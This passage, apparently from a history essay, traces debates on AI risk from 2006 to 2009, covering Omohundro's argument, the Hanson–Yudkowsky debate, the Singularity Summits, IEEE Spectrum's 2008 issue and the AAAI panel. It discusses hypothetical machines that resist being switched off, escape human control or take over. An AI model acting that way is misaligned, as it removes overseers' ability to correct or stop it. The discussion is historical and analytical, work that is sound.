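Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not try to avoid being switched off, because it evaluated only chess positions and had no representation of its power supply. Omohundro's argument applies to a machine whose model of the world includes itself, its owner and its off switch, and that can use this model to plan.

The machine must also pursue its goal in a fairly strong sense. A commenter called Roko, responding to Yudkowsky's account of his awakening, denied that every mind does so, and described a program that does A, then B, then A again forever. Another commenter replied that this program maximises alternation. Roko answered that any behaviour can be described that way, so the description is trivial. That seems right, and it matters because a program that merely alternates will not stop anyone from unplugging it. The chess robot is dangerous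 because it compares possible futures and picks the one with the most wins. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become more like the chess robot, since inconsistent choices waste resources, but Roko had seen no evidence that they would.

### Alien goals and a fast transition

Omohundro took the machine's goal as given, while Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), deals with where the goal comes from and how long people would have to correct a bad one.

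Yudkowsky argues that people understand other minds by consulting their own, which works among humans because they all have the same kind of brain. He mentions the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a monster from another planet carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists never asked why a creature that evolved separately would find her attractive. He sees the same mistake in expecting a very intelligent machine to be kind or to resent its makers. Such a machine could kill people without hating them, because it could have another use for their atoms.

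The makers may also fail to give the machine the goal they intended. Yudkowsky retells a story, probably apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network, a program that learns from examples, passed its tests but failed in use. The photographs with tanks were from cloudy days and those without were from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

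To explain how quickly AI might improve itself, he compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 others to split. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,667 in all before the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process keeps growing. Researchers could therefore improve a machine for years without seeing anything dramatic, then set off self-sustaining growth with one small change.

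The physicists could calculate their figure before they ran the reactor, but nobody knew the figure for AI, or whether it would stay constant. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree on a similar question, whether returns to intelligence diminish. So the analogy shows how a sudden transition could happen but gives little reason to think it will. The possibility was enough for Yudkowsky's practical conclusion that nobody should rely on having time to correct mistakes.

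### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky argued that a single project's AI might improve itself from harmless to unstoppable within weeks. Robin Hanson, an economist who had started the blog where Yudkowsky was then writing, thought this very unlikely. They debated it there in November and December 2008, and the Institute later published their posts as a book.

Hanson's main objection was that no single project would get so far ahead of the rest of the world. In his view, ability comes mostly from many small improvements, any one group makes only a few of them, and others soon buy or copy whatever works. The industrial revolution sped up growth enormously, yet no workshop overtook the world economy.

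Hanson found support in the career of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In 2000 Yudkowsky had called Lenat's program Eurisko, which could modify its own rules, the best existing example of a seed AI. Lenat had concluded that such programs stall because they know too little, and he spent decades building Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson thought this lesson was sound.

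Yudkowsky answered with the example of human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' and have much the same design, but people have been to the Moon, so a modest change in design can matter a great deal. He added that human brains have never been able to redesign themselves, whereas an AI might be able to.

More historical evidence supported Hanson, though all of it came from economies in which people did the inventing. If he was right, many machines with many owners would advance together, and people would get more warning. That would make a sudden seizure of power by one machine much less likely. But it would not resolve Moravec's worry that people could no longer afford to live among faster competitors, or Omohundro's argument about goals.

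### Kurzweil and the Singularity Summits

Apart from the readers of a small group of websites, few people followed these arguments. Far more read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His favourite illustration of exponential growth was the project to sequence the human genome, which was 1% complete after seven of its fifteen planned years. At one doubling a year, 1% becomes 100% in about seven years, and the project finished on schedule.

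Kurzweil devoted a chapter of the book to dangers. He conceded that no technical safeguard would reliably restrain a greater intelligence, and hoped instead that machines would develop within human society and adopt its values. But most readers probably remembered the promised benefits more than the dangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), summarised the book as a forecast that people would upload their brains to computers and achieve "the dreams of the ancient religions". Aaronson thought this was possible within a century, but less likely than its enthusiasts supposed.

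In the mailing-list message *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, Yudkowsky (2006) called Kurzweil a serious and honest futurist but said his book contained "far, far too many details to be true". Every added detail makes a forecast less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. Ten independent details that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all coming true. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not shown any particular detail to be wrong. His rule also counts against warnings that depend on a fast transition, a bad goal and a decisive lead all occurring together.

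Yet the Institute gave Kurzweil its best platform, the Singularity Summit. The Institute and Stanford University held the first Summit at Stanford in May 2006, with money from Thiel. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke, as did Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised the Stanford debate of 2000. The San Francisco Chronicle called the event a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. Omohundro presented his argument at the second Summit, in 2007.

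Speakers at the third Singularity Summit, in San Jose in October 2008, seem to have said little about danger. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), an enthusiastic account by an attendee, describes talks on faster chips, simulated brains, sociable robots, brain implants and prizes for inventors. An economist said that people who expected paradise within thirty years would avoid dangerous activities and lose interest in learning languages. Wood singles out only the science journalist John Horgan as less optimistic. Horgan doubted that progress was as fast as the others claimed but, in Wood's account, did not mention machines escaping control.

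In the Guardian article *Will machines outsmart man?*, Grossman (2008) reported a warning from the entrepreneur Marshall Brain that robots would put 50 million people out of work. But she opened with technology startups hoping for a sudden rise in sales, repeated the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", and thought that the promise of immortality gave the event "the feel of a religious movement". She gave the speakers' ages beside their forecasts, including Kurzweil, who was 60 and took 250 supplements a day in the hope of living long enough to see the singularity. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the singularity "nonsense".

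A year later more than 800 people came to the fourth Summit, in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. *Machine Intelligence*, Myers's (2009) report for Forbes, describes two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London and wild applause for Kurzweil. The Institute's president, Michael Vassar, told Myers that humans after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish", a remark she placed between Kurzweil's forecast and a popular talk on self-driving cars.

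### Why hope and warning shared a platform

The hopeful and the worried both believed that superintelligence was likely and would matter more than almost anything else, which most people at the time found absurd. They also wanted much the same future. Yudkowsky feared an unfriendly superintelligence but still hoped to build a friendly one. Kurzweil's website had published an introduction called *What is Friendly AI?* in 2001, four years before his book came out. Kurzweil could also draw a large audience, which a small charity seeking donors and recruits could not easily do alone.

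The arrangement brought the warning listeners it would not otherwise have had. David Chalmers spoke at the New York Summit and developed his talk into his 2010 philosophy paper. But the arrangement also encouraged outsiders to judge the warning together with the vitamins and the predicted dates. The comparison with religion is a fair criticism of people who are sure that technology will save them before they die, but it does not apply to Omohundro's argument, which does not depend on a predicted date or a promised benefit.

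Some of the distrust was justified. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that Yudkowsky made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. His prediction of a nanotechnology war by 2015 is an obvious example. The Institute was also asking for money to build the same technology it warned about.

Many computer scientists paid no attention. A doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended the New York Summit told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. Horgan, by contrast, interviewed Yudkowsky for an online video programme in 2008. He admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

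## The IEEE Spectrum singularity issue of June 2008

In June 2008, four months before the Singularity Summit in San Jose, the magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted a special issue to the singularity. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, publishes the magazine, so the subject reached many working engineers who would never have attended a Summit. The issue, which the economics blog Econlib (2008) called a symposium, contained commissioned articles, short comments from ten prominent technologists and scientists, and a chart of who believed what.

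The writers mostly argued about whether anyone could build a conscious machine, how soon, and whether people might escape death by moving into one. Vinge, Hanson and the roboticist Rodney Brooks considered what such machines might do to everyone else, but the contributors paid very little attention to how people might control the machines.

### How the editors chose the writers

Glenn Zorpette, the magazine's executive editor, explains how the contributors were chosen in his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*. The editors invited about half a dozen people whose achievements and writings had impressed them and who, with a few exceptions, had neither embraced nor rejected "singularity dogma" in public. Vinge, who got the last word in the issue, was plainly one of the exceptions. The rule tended to exclude the people who had thought longest about the control problem, because nearly all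 of them had taken a side by 2008. Zorpette's list of contributors does not include Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro.

Zorpette repeated the joke that the singularity is the "rapture of the geeks", complained that science journalists wrote about it credulously, and noted that believers predict fabulous advances in a period "so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". This last point is a shrewd criticism of Kurzweil's dates, but it doesn't apply to people who expect a disaster in the same period, because a prediction that machines will kill them offers no such hope.

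Zorpette mentions the danger in only one sentence, where he credits science fiction writers with scenarios in which machines prey on people. He regrets that the debate is "too rarely a real argument" and blames a fixation on avoiding death, but his own introduction is mostly about death and consciousness. He also writes that the idea of a conscious machine is central to every version of the singularity, but Good's version depends only on skill at designing machines.

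### Consciousness and uploading

Several of the articles share Zorpette's emphasis. John Horgan, the science journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky the same year, wrote about how little anyone understands the brain. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a reader's post on MetaFilter, summarizes his argument that recreating consciousness in a computer is too difficult to happen any time soon. Sally Adee, an intern at the magazine, reported on a project to map the human brain in enough detail to recreate it. Zorpette said that Horgan, Adee and the issue's two neuroscientists all agreed that existing knowledge of how a brain creates consciousness "adds up to almost nothing".

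In Andy Ross's abridgement of the issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi write that someone will eventually build a conscious machine, though perhaps not in the way the popular scenarios suppose. Their article rests on Tononi's *integrated information theory*, which measures consciousness by how much information a system produces as a whole, beyond what its parts produce separately. A camera sensor with a million on-off photodiodes can record 2 to the power of a million different patterns. But each photodiode works alone, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would lose nothing, and the chip scores zero. Cutting the connections in the relevant parts of a brain would destroy a great deal of information. To test a machine, Koch and Tononi would show it a picture and ask for a concise description of the scene, which no program of the time could give.

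Koch and Tononi mention one danger to people who upload themselves. Once a mind is a pattern of electrons, others could copy, edit, sell, pirate or delete it.

They also argue that a machine could be conscious without emotions, self-reflection or any contact with its surroundings. They do not connect this to the control problem, but such a machine might experience something and threaten nobody. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, has a reason to disable its off switch whether or not it experiences anything. A complete theory of consciousness would therefore be of very little help in judging whether machines were dangerous, though it would help a lot in deciding how people ought to treat them.

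The issue also profiled Kurzweil together with Neil Gershenfeld, an MIT physicist who worked on bringing computation into physical objects. Tekla Perry built the profile around David Dalrymple, a sixteen-year-old graduate student who had worked with both men and wanted to reconcile their ideas. Kurzweil looked forward to virtual worlds that would compete with the real one and eventually replace it. Gershenfeld expected the boundary between "bits and atoms" to disappear. In the remarks that Ross reprints, neither man mentions the dangers that Kurzweil had covered in a chapter of his 2005 book.

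### Brooks on a gradual merger

Rodney Brooks, who taught at MIT and was chief technical officer of the robot maker iRobot, did not think machines would become smarter than people and decide to take over. Still, he agreed with the singularitarians on a good deal. He held that people are machines made of biomolecules, and he expected engineers to build an artificial general intelligence one day. He called the arguments predicting a machine utopia or a war with the machines plausible, but added that "plausibility is by no means certainty".

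His disagreement was partly about pace. He expected machines to become more intelligent generation by generation, under the usual economic and social pressures, so that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". He strongly suspected that human-like intelligence would not arrive before 2030, and he named four abilities that it would need:

- a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects
- a four-year-old's use of language
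- a six-year-old's dexterity
- an eight-year-old's understanding of other people

A machine with all four might take ten years to build, or a hundred. Brooks acknowledged that some part of intelligence might not be computation.

He also said that people were already beginning to put technology into their bodies. He expected this to continue until there was no purely biological "us" for machines to take over from, and he thought people would stay a step ahead of their robots by adopting every advance that went into the robots.

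This works only if engineers can put an advance into a person about as quickly as into a robot. Another article in the same issue contains evidence that they were far from doing so. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann reports that a person with a brain implant or similar device could send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, or about five letters. He was arguing against people who extrapolate from such figures, and did not mention Brooks. But a program can take in a new module in seconds, and someone who sends five letters a minute is unlikely to keep up by merging with it. In 1993 Vinge had raised a different concern about merging, that it would create an elite. Brooks writes "we" throughout, and does not say what happens to people who cannot afford the upgrades or do not want them.

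His gradual timetable is a better reason for calm, since slow change gives people time to notice faults and repair them. Hanson gave Yudkowsky much the same reason that autumn.

Brooks also hoped to build a robot that people would feel bad about switching off, "as if they were extinguishing a life", and he meant this as a measure of success. Omohundro had just explained why a machine might try to stop its owner from switching it off. A robot like the one Brooks had in mind might do so more easily, because its owner would already be reluctant.

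### Hanson's robot economy

Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* has the most detailed treatment of what intelligent machines might do to people. He begins with growth rates. By his estimates, the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. The switch to farming thus made growth about 250 times as fast, and the switch to industry then multiplied that rate by about 60.

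If another switch followed the same pattern, Hanson writes, the world economy would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month. His own figures give a slightly slower pace, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks and divided by 60 is three months. Two well-documented switches are also weak evidence of a pattern. Hanson concedes that it would be foolish to expect all of the pattern to continue, but thinks it would also be foolish to ignore it.

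Only something that affects the whole economy could cause such a jump. Farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a small share of output in rich countries, while about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages. So Hanson looks for a cheap replacement for human labour. He doubts that anyone will soon discover how intelligence works, and proposes to copy it instead, by a method called *whole brain emulation*:

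1. Scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record the type and location of every part of every neuron.
2. Build a computer model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.
3. Run the models together. If the scan and models are accurate enough, the result behaves as the original brain would.
4. Copy it. The first machine might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth only thousands.

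This only partly answers Horgan. A person can copy a document in a language he does not read, but somebody still has to find out which details of a neuron matter.

Hanson then says that such machines could be conscious, have wills of their own, and be selfish or even malevolent. He accepts that wars between robots and humans would be possible, but points out that few differences between people lead to war. Short people do not plot to murder tall people, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars mostly break out between separate nations and ethnic groups, so he concludes that robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone.

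The comparison suits Hanson's robots better than the ones other people imagine. His are emulations, or copies of human brains, and would presumably start out with human affections and a human conscience. A machine designed from scratch might have neither, and Yudkowsky's chapter of the same year is largely a warning against assuming them. Short and tall people are also about equally powerful, while Hanson's machines can think faster than people and might live by the billion in a space the size of one skyscraper. They would therefore have less to fear from a war and less to gain from trading with humans.

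Hanson expected the more serious changes to come through wages, property and management. He pictured human work as land above a rising sea, with machines taking over the tasks that the water covers. This lowers the wages of the people who did those tasks, but machines also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. So far the gain had outweighed the loss. If machines came close to human ability at nearly everything, a small further rise in the water could cover many jobs at once. If it covered all of them, most people could no longer live on their wages.

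Hanson nevertheless thought people could live comfortably, because the wealth of those who owned land and businesses would grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of it would be enough to live on. This would provide only for owners and for anyone they or a government chose to support, and it assumes that the machines would go on respecting human property. Moravec had expected robotic industries to price people out. Hanson's own article describes a milder version of this, in which tiny robots living in skyscrapers pay "astronomical rents that would exclude most humans".

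Hanson also expected organisations to put fast machine minds into key positions of authority, since slow human committees and regulators could not keep up. He presented this as a gain in efficiency, but Kaczynski had expected people to lose control in nearly the same way. Hanson's article is therefore more worrying than his remark about the short and the tall suggests, though he wrote it as a forecast, not a warning.

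### Jones and Nordmann against the forecasts

The semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold, the physicist Richard Jones and Nordmann had the job of explaining where the singularitarians were, in Zorpette's word, "myopic".

Jones (2008), in *Rupturing the nanotech rapture*, argued that tiny machines might one day repair the human body but would be "more bio than bot". He was criticising the miniature robot designs that Eric Drexler had popularised and that Kurzweil relied on for his hopes of a very long life. Ralph Merkle, who had opposed Joy at Stanford in 2000, and Robert Freitas defended those designs in a reply. Jones (2009), in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, answered that he saw huge promise in nanoscale medicine and thought only the robots were a mistake.

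Jones was writing about medicine, but Joy's grey goo is also a swarm of Drexler's machines. If Jones was right, he had weakened one of the chief fears of 2000 along with one of the chief hopes. The fear that remains is biological, because a nanobot that is more biological than mechanical sounds much like a microbe, and Joy's warning about microbes had held up better than the rest of his warning.

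In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) disputed the idea that technology is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers get faster. He accepted that productivity had risen steeply since about 1750, but attributed this to the spread of capitalism, which creates new markets and divides labour more finely, and did not accept it as a measure of inventiveness.

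In his view, even a real acceleration would not justify the forecasts. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held partly because manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Nobody had made a similar plan for neuroscience. He thought such claims survived because large research projects bring together specialists who cannot check each other's work, so an engineer who would reject a wild claim about chips has to take a physiologist's claims on trust.

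A reader called TomC replied on the magazine's website in 2009 with a long list of changes since 1957, from pacemakers to the shipping container. His better objection was that past acceleration supports the case for a singularity but is not essential to it. He argued that the case depends on whether someone can build an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann had barely discussed. This is right about Good's argument, which doesn't use historical curves, but it is less fair to Nordmann where he was replying to Kurzweil, who used them heavily.

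Hanson partly agreed with Nordmann, writing that world output since 1950 gives little support to the idea that growth has been speeding up recently. But Hanson expected a sudden change after a long steady period, while Nordmann saw no reason to expect one.

Nordmann's complaint about ethics has lasted better than his history of inventions. He accused singularitarians of drawing the "moral imagination into a speculative no-man's-land" while societies had real problems with technologies already in use. He aimed this at "enthusiasts and doomsayers alike", so it applied to warnings as much as to promises. Sue Lange, a reader who kept a website about the singularity, called it the most important statement in the article. The complaint is strong if the danger is remote or imaginary, or if it competes with present problems for the same people and money. Nordmann argues at length that the forecasts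 are bad, but he gives no evidence that anyone had neglected a present problem because of them.

### Vinge's five routes

In *Signs of the singularity*, Vinge (2008) stood by his 1993 claim that, barring a great catastrophe, he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence had not arrived by 2030. He also added a fifth route to the four he had listed in 1993. In this route, which he called Digital Gaia, the tiny processors inside everyday objects together become a superhuman being. He thought people would notice this one, because "reality itself would wake up".

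He was less sure that they would notice one of the original four scenarios, in which a network and its users become superhuman together. In that case, he wrote, there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Brooks had worried about something similar. At the 2007 Singularity Summit he asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at Google, whether the company had seen any unexpected properties emerge in its computers, and Norvig said it had not. An undetected mind would be hard to control, because nobody would know to monitor its motives or switch it off.

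Vinge also argued in the issue that the change could be sudden, in a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces. He imagines a research group trying out variations on a general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and the result transforms the world in a matter of hours. He thinks this possible because malicious software can spread very fast, as the Slammer worm did across the internet within minutes in 2003, and because humans, when they arose, could change their surroundings far faster than any other animal.

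The Slammer worm is good evidence of how quickly a finished program can spread. But it did not become more capable during its outbreak, so it is not evidence of how quickly a program might improve. The rise of humans did involve a very large gain in ability, but it took many thousands of years. Vinge can shorten this to hours only by adding his older argument that machines would think much faster than people. And fast thinking does not help much if the machine has to build new hardware or wait for laboratory results.

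Gizmodo's reviewer told readers that Vinge thought the singularity would probably be sudden. In the quoted passage, however, Vinge writes only of the "possibility" of a hard takeoff, and uses "probably" only to say that deliberate research would cause it. The difference matters because Vinge was much more hopeful about a gradual change than a sudden one.

Vinge was also the only contributor who replied to the others. He told Nordmann that using trends for outright forecasts is "asking for embarrassment", and claimed only that the trends raise the possibility of a singularity. He conceded to Brooks that if thinking is not computation, this could stop the whole development, but pointed out that some routes, such as drugs that improve the brain, do not rely on computation.

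### Ten short answers

The feature "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity" printed comments from ten people, most of them engineers, scientists or founders of technology companies. The table summarizes each comment, using Ross's abridgement.

| Respondent | Will it happen, and when? | What would follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Possibly someday, but he doubts it will be in the next couple of centuries | Enormous effects, because the highest sentient beings on Earth would no longer be human |
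| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing and Numenta | Never, if it means runaway growth in intelligence; machines more intelligent than people will come, perhaps quickly | Machines will be creative, and some will be self-aware |
| John Casti, researcher on complex systems | The idea is sound, and only the time frame is in question | The end of human supremacy; a new species appears and goes its separate way |
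| T. J. Rodgers, head of Cypress Semiconductor | He does not believe in it | People will go on living longer and better without it |
| Eric Hahn, investor and former Netscape executive | Machine intelligence is one of computing's great remaining problems | He is not worried, but hopes the new intelligence does not run Windows |
| Gordon Bell, computer designer at Microsoft Research | He basically supports the idea but has trouble seeing the steps that lead there | Less need for "humankind as we know it" |
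| Steven Pinker, psychologist | There is "not the slightest reason" to believe in it | – |
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time | – |
| Jim Fruchterman, founder of the technology charity Benetech | Plausible, as a major shift in the rate of technological change | Futurists predict changes in society much less well than they predict chips |
| Esther Dyson, technology investor | The singularity that interests her will come from biology | – |

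Casti and Hofstadter make the gravest statements in the table, and both make them calmly. Casti expects humans to lose their place as the dominant species but assumes, without giving a reason, that humans and machines will then part on good terms. Moravec's marsupials could not separate from their competitors in this way, because both were competing for the same continent.

Hofstadter was probably calm because he thought the singularity was far off. In an interview that readers discussed the same month in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass "it certainly would spell the end of human life". He said he would find a world with AI too alien and preferred one in which computers were still "very very stupid". He already thought the outcome would be terrible, but he was confident that neither he nor his grandchildren would see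 it, so he had no reason to campaign, though he later lost that confidence.

Hahn and Pinker were unworried for different reasons. Hahn thought machine intelligence was a fine problem, but less valuable than improving health and education for people already alive. He dismissed the danger by naming two films, *The Matrix* and *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, without saying why they were wrong. Pinker rejected the premise that a singularity was coming. He listed the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars of his childhood, none of which arrived, and concluded that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely. This is a sound objection to anyone whose only argument is a vivid picture, but it does not answer Good, who offered premises that a critic can examine one at a time. Pinker did challenge one common premise when he said that processing power is not "pixie dust",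 as Lanier had argued about software.

Hawkins gave the best argument of the ten. He said intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a machine can't become much more intelligent just by redesigning itself. It also has to learn, which takes time. He also said exponential growth consumes exponentially more matter and energy, so it eventually reaches a limit. This is close to Thorstad's later case against the intelligence explosion, and it has the same gap, since Hawkins still expected machines more intelligent than people, possibly soon.

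The other sceptics gave weaker reasons. Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which he thought people would have seen by now if it existed. But nobody should expect to have seen a machine that no one has built yet. Moore, whose law many of the forecasts relied on, said he did not know why he felt as he did. He mentioned fingers and other parts of the body, and doubted that machines would reach that level of complexity even if they became intellectually more capable than people. But a machine that was better at thinking than people would meet Good's definition even if it were worse with its hands.

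None of the ten comments in Ross's text discusses what goals a machine would have or how people might correct it. The magazine returned to the subject in 2017, after the public warnings of 2014 and 2015, with *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, a similar collection of opinions from contributors including Kurzweil, Brooks and Hanson. The question of whether people should worry about machines that rival them in every area appears near the start of its introduction.

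### The chart and the reception

Paul Wallich compiled the chart, "Who's Who in the Singularity", which readers could download as a poster. It gave each person a colour for the strength of his belief, a "central argument" and a quotation. Bostrom appeared in green, which meant "true believer, thinks it will happen within 30 years". In a blog comment, he complained that this label conflicted with the quotation beside it, which was accurate and in which he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. The two were just about compatible, since thirty years from 2008 ran to 2038, but "true believer" is a poor description of someone who gives those odds. He also rejected the central argument that the chart attributed to him, that people would one day regret not having brought about the singularity sooner.

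The mistake was easy to make in a chart that sorted people by belief and date. Bostrom doubted that superintelligence would come soon and thought it might be disastrous when it came. The chart's colors could not show that position, and a reader who saw his name in green would have grouped him with Kurzweil.

Editing also pushed other contributors towards the extremes. Hanson compared the published opening of his article with the last draft he had sent, which said that the future economy "may follow" a break as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In the published version, he expected it to follow a more dramatic one. The Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* points out that the contents page said Jones's nanobots violated the laws of physics, while the article's subtitle said that biological ones could repair the body. In *Coming soon (or not)*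 (2008), a post on his blog, Jones says only that the piece "ended up with" its title.

Readers disagreed about which side the issue had taken. jbcarr83 (2008), in *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, a Slashdot post that drew 483 comments, said that most of the articles supported the view that the singularity would happen. The Foresight Institute found the overall tenor sceptical. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on what a reader means by the singularity. Brooks, Koch and Tononi expected conscious machines eventually but doubted that anyone then alive would escape death by moving into one.

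Technology blogs mostly enjoyed the issue. Kottke.org ranked IEEE Spectrum with the New Yorker and Wired, and Gizmodo's reviewer thought the whole issue was worth reading seriously. Sceptics of nanotechnology liked Jones's contribution. People who already took the singularity seriously were less impressed. The writer Bostrom was replying to thought poorly of the issue but singled out Wallich's chart for praise.

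The disagreement was friendly in person. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Zorpette and Horgan as speakers at the October Summit, along with Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

Hanson wrote that reading the whole issue saddened him, because opponents rarely engaged with each other and each side could keep believing that the other had missed its main arguments. There was even less debate about control. Hanson and Brooks each gave a reason why machines would not turn on people, and no one in the issue answered either of them with Omohundro's or Yudkowsky's argument, although both arguments were available in 2008.

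The replies appeared on blogs. In the comment about the chart, Bostrom also discussed an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. He agreed with Yudkowsky that an oracle whose only goal was accurate answers might be as destructive as the giant calculator in Bostrom's 2002 paper. But he thought it might be easier to find constraints that prevent such side effects than to solve Friendly AI in general, and he wanted people to consider the idea further. He also said that Hanson and Yudkowsky had often discussed the singularity but always seemed to stop too early, and he asked them to try, just once, to get to the bottom of their disagreement. They began their long debate that November.

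## The AI profession examines the warnings, 2008 to 2012

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of AI's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of twenty-five people, including himself, on the field's long-term future. One of its tasks was to respond to the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. In August 2009 the panel's chairs reported that its members were mostly sceptical and suggested telling the public so, but they never published a full account of the reasons.

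### Why Horvitz called the panel

In its charge to the panel, AAAI cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. It asked members to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, and whether the field needed policies to constrain autonomous systems or guidelines for research. This was new for a scientific society. Chalmers noted the following year that Good's paper had been little appreciated in its day, and that most discussion since had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's events.

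No breakthrough in AI prompted the study. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he had expected to have to make "some sort of statement or assessment" sooner or later because the "technorati" and people worried about intelligent machines were growing louder. He thought technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture.

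Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members included the prominent machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued in public against the warnings. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not members. The panel conferred by phone and email for several months, then met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's photograph of the weekend shows nineteen people, including Ng but not Etzioni.

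Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for moving genetic material between organisms. They had already halted some experiments because they feared biohazards, and the meeting led to guidelines that allowed the work to continue. Paul Berg, who organised that meeting, told the New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opinion hardened, as it had over genetically modified food.

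Horvitz and Selman (2009) make less of the parallel with the biologists' Asilomar meeting in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally crisp report, but "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced fast progress and a moratorium, while AI researchers openly called progress in their field disappointing. The biologists could also name the experiments that worried them, but nobody in 2009 could say which line of AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion, so the panel had no specific research to pause.

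### What the interim report found

The panel worked in three groups. The first, led by David McAllester, examined the pace of progress and control. Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on more immediate problems.

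The panel's members still agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish its different kinds, and work out how likely and how risky each would be.

This second proposal is hard to reconcile with the advice on outreach. If the idea still needed a definition and its likelihood needed technical work, it was too early to assure the public that the likelihood was low. The proposal on verification was easier for everyone to support because it would help with ordinary faults as well as the control problem.

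The second group, under Milind Tambe, covered shorter-term challenges. It recommended work on using AI to protect privacy, on smooth handovers between automated systems and people, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also wanted researchers to prepare for malicious software that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret, although the chairs knew of no such attack. The third group, under David Waltz, considered who is liable when an autonomous system causes costly, unforeseen harm, and what happens to people who interact with machines that appear to care about them.

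AAAI had asked Tambe's group about the nature and timing of disruptive advances, but the interim report gives no dates. Panel members did give estimates at a public briefing in Pasadena on 15 July, which IJCAI announced in *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). According to Campbell's New Scientist article *Smart machines* (2009), they said the panel members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000.

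According to Campbell, most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Dietterich added that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", systems that are good at one narrow task. This was a fair description of the field in 2009, but it is evidence about timing. A member could accept it whether they expected human-level AI in 20 years or 1,000, though they would have much more reason to start work on control if they expected it in 20.

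The interim report has even less on whether such a machine would be dangerous. Omohundro had published his argument about the chess robot the year before, but Horvitz and Selman don't mention it. They write that popular novels and films had fuelled the fear of losing control.

### The New York Times story

The public heard about the panel before the interim report came out. John Markoff's New York Times article was headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and a photograph of a robot plugging itself in was captioned "Servant now, master later?" Markoff began by reporting that computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

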